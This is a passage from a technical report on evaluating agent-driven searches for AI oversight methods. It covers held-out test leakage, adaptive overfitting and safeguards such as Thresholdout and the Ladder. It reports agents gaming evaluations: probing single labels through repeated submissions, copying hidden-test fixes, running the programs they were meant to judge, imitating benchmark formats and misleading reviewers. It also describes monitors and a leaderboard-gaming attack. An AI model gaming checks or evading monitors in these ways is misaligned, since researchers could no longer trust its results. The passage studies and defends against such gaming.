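- Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets no outside help, and any time it spends trying configurations counts as training time.

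Each set of rules had its own tuned baseline. The best externally tuned entry trained models about 28% faster than its baseline, and the best self-tuning entry about 8% faster. On the seven tasks that both completed, the best self-tuning entry was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline, although it used one machine and the baseline used five to try configurations in parallel.

A test of oversight methods could use the same two rules. Each method, old or new, would come with a range of hyperparameters. The team would try five configurations in each setting and use the weak labels to choose among them. A second score would use one fixed configuration in every setting.

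The first competition also used held-out variants of six of its eight tasks, with changes such as a different activation function or normalisation layer. The organisers could create the variants only after entrants had frozen their algorithms. An algorithm that couldn't train a variant quickly enough lost its score on the original task. This rule cancelled seven scores under external tuning and two under self-tuning, but removing the variants would only have swapped two entries in the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping the variants, because one or two more ordinary tasks would bring similar benefits with less compute. Scoring one externally tuned entry took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

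That advice probably doesn't apply to automated method searches. AlgoPerf competitors knew the variants were coming, which may have discouraged them from fitting their algorithms to the original tasks. Agents in a search may get hundreds of scores from the settings they are tuning on, and the August methods tuned on a single benchmark mostly failed on others. The AlgoPerf variants were also small changes, more like new examples from a familiar dataset than a new kind of task.

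The 2026 results come from the self-tuning track, which scored entries on nine ordinary tasks, including training a language model. Only the batch size could vary between tasks. The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on six of the nine. It had also won the track in the first competition, so it kept its lead with a new task and new hardware.

### What the two 2026 searches cost

The table fills in the ledger for the agents and humans in both studies.

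| Cost | April: agents | April: humans | August: agents | August: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Two researchers for seven days | Up to 240 agent-hours and about 150 scored methods per fault | 30 ideas for seven faults, up to eight hours each, no feedback |
| Selection | Best score, with unlimited submissions | Best of four earlier methods | Best of about 150 | Best of about four ideas per fault |
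| Retuning | Allowed on mathematics and code, amount not reported | Tuned on all three datasets, amount not reported | None | None |
| Training | Under two hours per student, 16 students for the 0.93 method | Under two hours per student, ensembles not reported | About 30 minutes on one GPU | Same limits, three seeds |
| Inference | 32 passes for the 0.93 method | Not reported | One model | One model |

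In April, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 and the humans 0.23. The two sides may have cost about the same. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, which would cost about $16,800 before computing at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues pay human researchers. But the humans spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had seven times as many hours. The result supports the claim that a large automated search can find something much better than well-known methods tuned for a week. It doesn't show how two researchers would have done if they had spent the week trying new ideas with the same scoring server.

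The human side of the August comparison was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. One researcher described the learning rate and other numbers in their proposal as starting values to tune, whereas the agents' methods had already been through many rounds of tuning. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, but on three of them every human idea had either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities.

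At $150 an hour, the 30 human ideas cost up to $36,000, or about $5,100 per fault. An agent search cost at most $960 per fault in agent time, plus about 75 GPU-hours of training, so agents were the cheaper way to get a high score on these benchmarks. But the agents had about 150 rounds of feedback per fault and the humans had none. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and humans refine them.

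Inflation from taking the best of 150 scores probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. If they scored methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 by then. The best of 20 scores is still somewhat inflated, but much less than the best of 150. The fairest comparison from such a search would be between the human ideas and each agent's first proposal, because neither had any feedback.

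The comparison between 30 searches that started from human ideas and 30 that didn't is better matched, because both sets had the same agents, training limits and scoring. In a smaller version on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one, and seven in which each of the five agents had a different one. The teams with five ideas started with more varied methods, but the variety disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead. These results support the narrower claim that a human starting idea adds little to such a search. They don't show what the same researchers would have achieved with 150 attempts of their own.

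The August study also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, to reduce all ten faults. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Its training used about 2,400 examples, while one published training pipeline used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the 2,400 examples cover only the winning attempt of more than 50 that the agent made. If the other attempts were of similar size, the search used about 120,000 examples. The agent was also optimising the audit score directly, while the published pipeline had to do much more than fix ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

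## Keeping the held-out settings unseen

Giving a discovered method and its baselines the same compute makes the comparison fair only if the search used no information about the test settings. Both the agents and the people running the search can learn about those settings without opening a test file.

### Five routes by which a setting leaks

| Route | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Files within the agent's reach | Logs show the agent opening, copying or looking for test data | Keep test data under a separate account or on another machine |
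| Scores that the evaluator returns | Many near-identical submissions, or scores that rise with no gain on fresh data | Return coarse totals, and only for the search settings |
| The agent's training knowledge | With no tools, the agent can recite test items or name the methods that work on the dataset | Build the setting from data later than the agent's training cut-off |
| People who drop a method after seeing its score | The log shows more methods run on the test settings than the team reports | Name the method and the analysis in writing beforehand, and report every run |
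| Reuse in later rounds of research | Gains on the old test settings are larger than gains on new ones | Log each use, then retire the setting |

The first route is the easiest to close. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug, found the correct fix and the hidden tests in its workspace, and copied the fix. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting every run from a fresh copy of the code, with no logs from earlier runs and no test data on the disk.

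An agent can't find the test data on disk if researchers assemble it only after the agent's search ends. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a forecasting study that did this. The paper also advises turning off internet access, because an agent could download or rebuild the data. But the study's test period ran from 2017 to 2025, so the agent's language model may have learned much of the data in training.

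Returned scores can reveal individual labels. In the April search by Wen and colleagues, agents changed only their answer to a single test example and saw which version got the higher PGR. One agent could learn five labels this way with about six submissions. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of research agents in which a separate evaluator does all the scoring. Agents see only their scores on the search data, and the system chooses the final solution using hidden selection data.

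Reporting even one held-out score per round reveals something about the held-out set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that improves agents automatically and reports only the pass rate on a frozen test set after each round, as a warning of overfitting. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 test cases. The other test sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. If anyone picks the round with the best test pass rate, the test set becomes a selection set. *Scientist World* (2026) avoids this by running its held-out suite only when an agent declares that it has finished.

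What an agent learned in training can help it on a held-out dataset even if it has never seen a test example. A model trained on the weak-to-strong literature has probably learned that the confidence loss works well on the 22 language datasets, so holding out one of those datasets hides little from it. A team can check for this by giving the agent only the dataset's name, with no tools or feedback, and asking which methods it would use.

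Choosing which results to report can also leak a test setting. If a team runs five equally good methods on its test settings and reports only the best score, luck makes that score too high, as it does for the winner of a search. Writing down predictions beforehand makes surprising results more credible. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the researchers had predicted that the solution found by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would not transfer, but the solution's core algorithm transferred best.

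### Why repeated scoring becomes unreliable

If a team writes down 150 methods before it scores any of them, it can calculate how much luck is likely to inflate the best score. In an agent search, each new method depends on earlier scores, so errors in those scores affect what the agents try next. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly reusing a holdout can mislead. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and set half of the examples aside as a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

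Reliable adaptive answers require more data. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) summarises how the number of examples has to grow with the number of questions. For example, going from 150 questions to 600 would take:

- about 1.3 times as many examples if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance;
- twice as many if the questions are adaptive and the evaluator adds random noise to each answer;
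- four times as many if the questions are adaptive and the evaluator returns plain averages.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a typical search will probably do better. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that, for arbitrary questions, no computationally efficient method can guarantee much better than the middle rate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant with no skill can get a high score on a competition leaderboard that reports plain averages. The participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of the ones kept. With 400 yes-or-no questions and 400 random submissions, the vote would score about 71% on those questions and 50% on new ones. Rounding scores to the nearest percentage point would not prevent this, because the attack still works when the rounding error is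 as large as one over the square root of the number of questions, which is 0.05 here, or five percentage points.

### Evaluators that reveal less

Dwork and colleagues propose an evaluator called Thresholdout, which compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

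With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout returns 0.72 for a classifier that scores 0.72 on the training data and 0.70 on the holdout, and roughly 0.70 for one that scores 0.80 and 0.70. In the experiment with random labels, it kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the idea but doesn't test the guarantee.

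The first score doesn't have to come from training data, so it could be the method's search score. This would work well for fresh examples from the search dataset. On a new dataset, the held-out score would often differ from the search score for legitimate reasons, and each difference would use up some of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's evaluator, the Ladder, returns a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so submitters get no feedback from small lucky gains. If the best accuracy is 0.70 and the margin is 0.02, a submission that scores 0.71 gets back 0.70. One that scores 0.735 gets back 0.74, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

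On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times larger with 10,000 submissions than with 100. The same increase in submissions raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the originals. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

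The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share findings but each have their own Ladder are like one participant with nine accounts. A team can avoid this by keeping one best score for the whole group.

### Why short strategies overfit less

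Research agents usually overfit far less than these worst cases allow. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest this is because successful training strategies are short. A strategy that takes only a few words to describe can't contain much information about the particular examples the agent used to choose it.

Their bound makes this precise. Suppose a model depends on the validation examples only through a description, and there are *N* possible descriptions. For any measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

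gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy ≤ √( ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

where *n* is the number of validation examples. The bound holds because each description corresponds to one model that doesn't depend on the validation examples in any other way. It is then enough to limit the chance that any of the *N* models gets a misleading score.

To keep *N* small, Bertran and colleagues used a stricter Ladder, in which the agent learns only whether each submission beat the best so far. They allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so *N* for the seventh is the number of ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions, which is 13,983,816. With *n* = 5,000 and a total failure chance of 5%, split evenly between the seven improvements, *δ* is about 0.0071. The logarithm is about 22.1, and the bound is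 √(22.1/10,000), or 4.7 percentage points. For the first improvement, *N* is 1 and the bound is 2.4 points, so the 49 further submissions only roughly double the bound.

The bound depends heavily on the number of examples. With 200 examples, about the average for a benchmark in the August study by Chen and colleagues, the same seven improvements give a bound of about 23 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 110,000 examples. Even a 4.7-point error would move PGR by about 0.24 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.20. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for classification, which is about half as wide at 94% accuracy.

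### The experiments with research agents

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting chat preferences. In the first experiment, a Claude agent called the explorer improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing the model's validation score each time. Another agent then summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, trained a new model using only that summary and the training data.

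The explorer set a new best score 41 times. In 38 of those cases, the reproducer matched or beat the explorer, within a tolerance of 5%. A reproducer given an empty summary only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the strategy made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance, but an 8-token one was not.

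The evidence here comes from the experiments, because the bound for written summaries is very loose. For a 32-token summary, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of about 20 points.

On all eight tasks in the second experiment, explorers that learned only whether they had improved did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy and accuracy on a separate holdout differed by at most 1.9 points. If agents searching for oversight methods behave the same way, hiding the exact scores would do little harm to the search.

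In their third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at all 38, and at six of the other 64. This is a useful test for blatant overfitting, but explorers often trained directly on the validation examples, and subtler overfitting may be harder to detect.

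### What these results leave out

For each task, Bertran and colleagues drew the training, validation and holdout examples from the same source. Their results therefore measure overfitting to a sample of examples, but don't show whether a strategy works on a new dataset or model family.

A shortcut that depends on the dataset can take very few words to describe. In April, agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one. This shortcut fits easily into 32 tokens, and a reproducer using it would get the same high score on the same dataset. It would pass the compression test but could still fail on problems from another source.

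The bound is also of little use if a team counts each setting as one example. With 12 settings, seven improvements in 50 submissions would give a bound of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out almost nothing. Testing one frozen method once would give a bound of 0.39. So even with a random sample of settings, a team can't safely reuse a dozen held-out settings the way it might reuse 5,000 examples.

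The bound also assumes that the agent learns about the validation examples only through the feedback, which is false if the agent memorised them in pretraining. Bertran and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because explorers improved gradually and very short summaries failed, but they recommend using data from after the model's training cut-off as a more direct answer.

### Submission caps, isolation and monitoring

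In April, Wen and colleagues found that capping how often agents could submit predictions suppressed cheating only when the cap was very tight, at about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. At any practical cap, agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts need little or no feedback. For example, an agent can get the answers without submitting anything by running the programs it is supposed to judge.

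The August study had more safeguards. Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract labels by changing one answer at a time. The agents received only aggregate results for each search benchmark. They knew from their instructions that a held-out benchmark existed, but not which one it was.

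Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, with no results. The system froze the text before any score came back and published it with the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Any edit to the code required new approval.

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. It confirmed 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods. These included unchanged resubmissions, ten cases with training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight that involved misleading the reviewer, and some cases were of more than one kind. No method that imitated a benchmark's format or misled the reviewer reached the top three on a leaderboard.

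The 39 are only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might try hard to. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) also reports checking every transcript for gaming, and warns that such checks can miss subtler problems, such as an agent interpreting the task instructions in its own favor.

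These measures also do little to keep agents from using public information about the held-out benchmarks. The August held-out benchmarks were public, agents could search the web, and the literature review covered known benchmarks for each fault. An agent could have read about a benchmark without knowing it was held out, and chosen a method that was likely to do well on it. The Petri audits are less exposed to this problem because the auditor model generates its scenarios during the test.

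### Retiring and replacing settings

A test setting is no longer unseen once its results are known. The researchers remember which methods worked there, the next round's agents can read the report, and later models may train on it. A team that plans to run several searches can manage this as follows:

1. Log each use of a held-out setting, with the date, the method and who saw the score. Informal checks count too.
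2. When the final test is over, report all the scores and move the used test settings into the search pool for the next round.
3. Build new test settings from data later than the training cut-off of the agent, the supervisor and the student, using the latest of the three dates.
4. Lock the new settings away until the next method is frozen.
5. In the next final test, run the previous winner on the new settings as well.

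Scoring the old winner on the new settings shows whether they are harder. Suppose the old winner averaged 0.60 on the old settings and the new method averages 0.50 on the new ones. If the old winner scores only 0.35 on the new settings, the new method is 0.15 better despite its lower average. The team should score both methods on the new settings at the same time, because an earlier run would reveal information about those settings.

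A new chat dataset may contain old questions, and a new contest problem may closely resemble an older one, so the team should search for near-copies before accepting a setting. The supply of new data is also limited. AIME, the school competition in the April mathematics testbed, produces about 30 problems a year. A team that runs three searches a year and tests each winner in 12 settings needs 36 new settings each year.

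New model families are easier to find. A model released after the search ended can't have been used in it, so a team can wait for the next open model and test the frozen method on it, using a new dataset as well.

### The cost of private test sets

Private settings are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check whether the labels are right, whether the "new" data differs much from the search data, or whether the team ran the baselines properly. They have to trust the team, which may also have developed the method.

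Label errors distort PGR more when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. A supervisor, student and ceiling with true accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 would have measured accuracies of 0.59, 0.68 and 0.77, and PGR would still be 0.5. But if the wrong labels tend to favour longer replies, a method that also favours longer replies will score too high. An outsider would need to see the examples to notice this.

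Public settings are hard to keep unseen. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so anyone can rerun their tests, but future agents can also study the released material and future models can train on it.

A team can make private settings easier to trust without publishing them at once. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. It can also describe how it built each setting, show a few examples that it leaves out of the scoring, and ask an outside group to hold the data and run the final test. Once the team retires a setting to the search pool, it can publish the setting in full, since the next search will use it anyway. Outsiders can then check the files against the hash, inspect the labels and rerun the scores.
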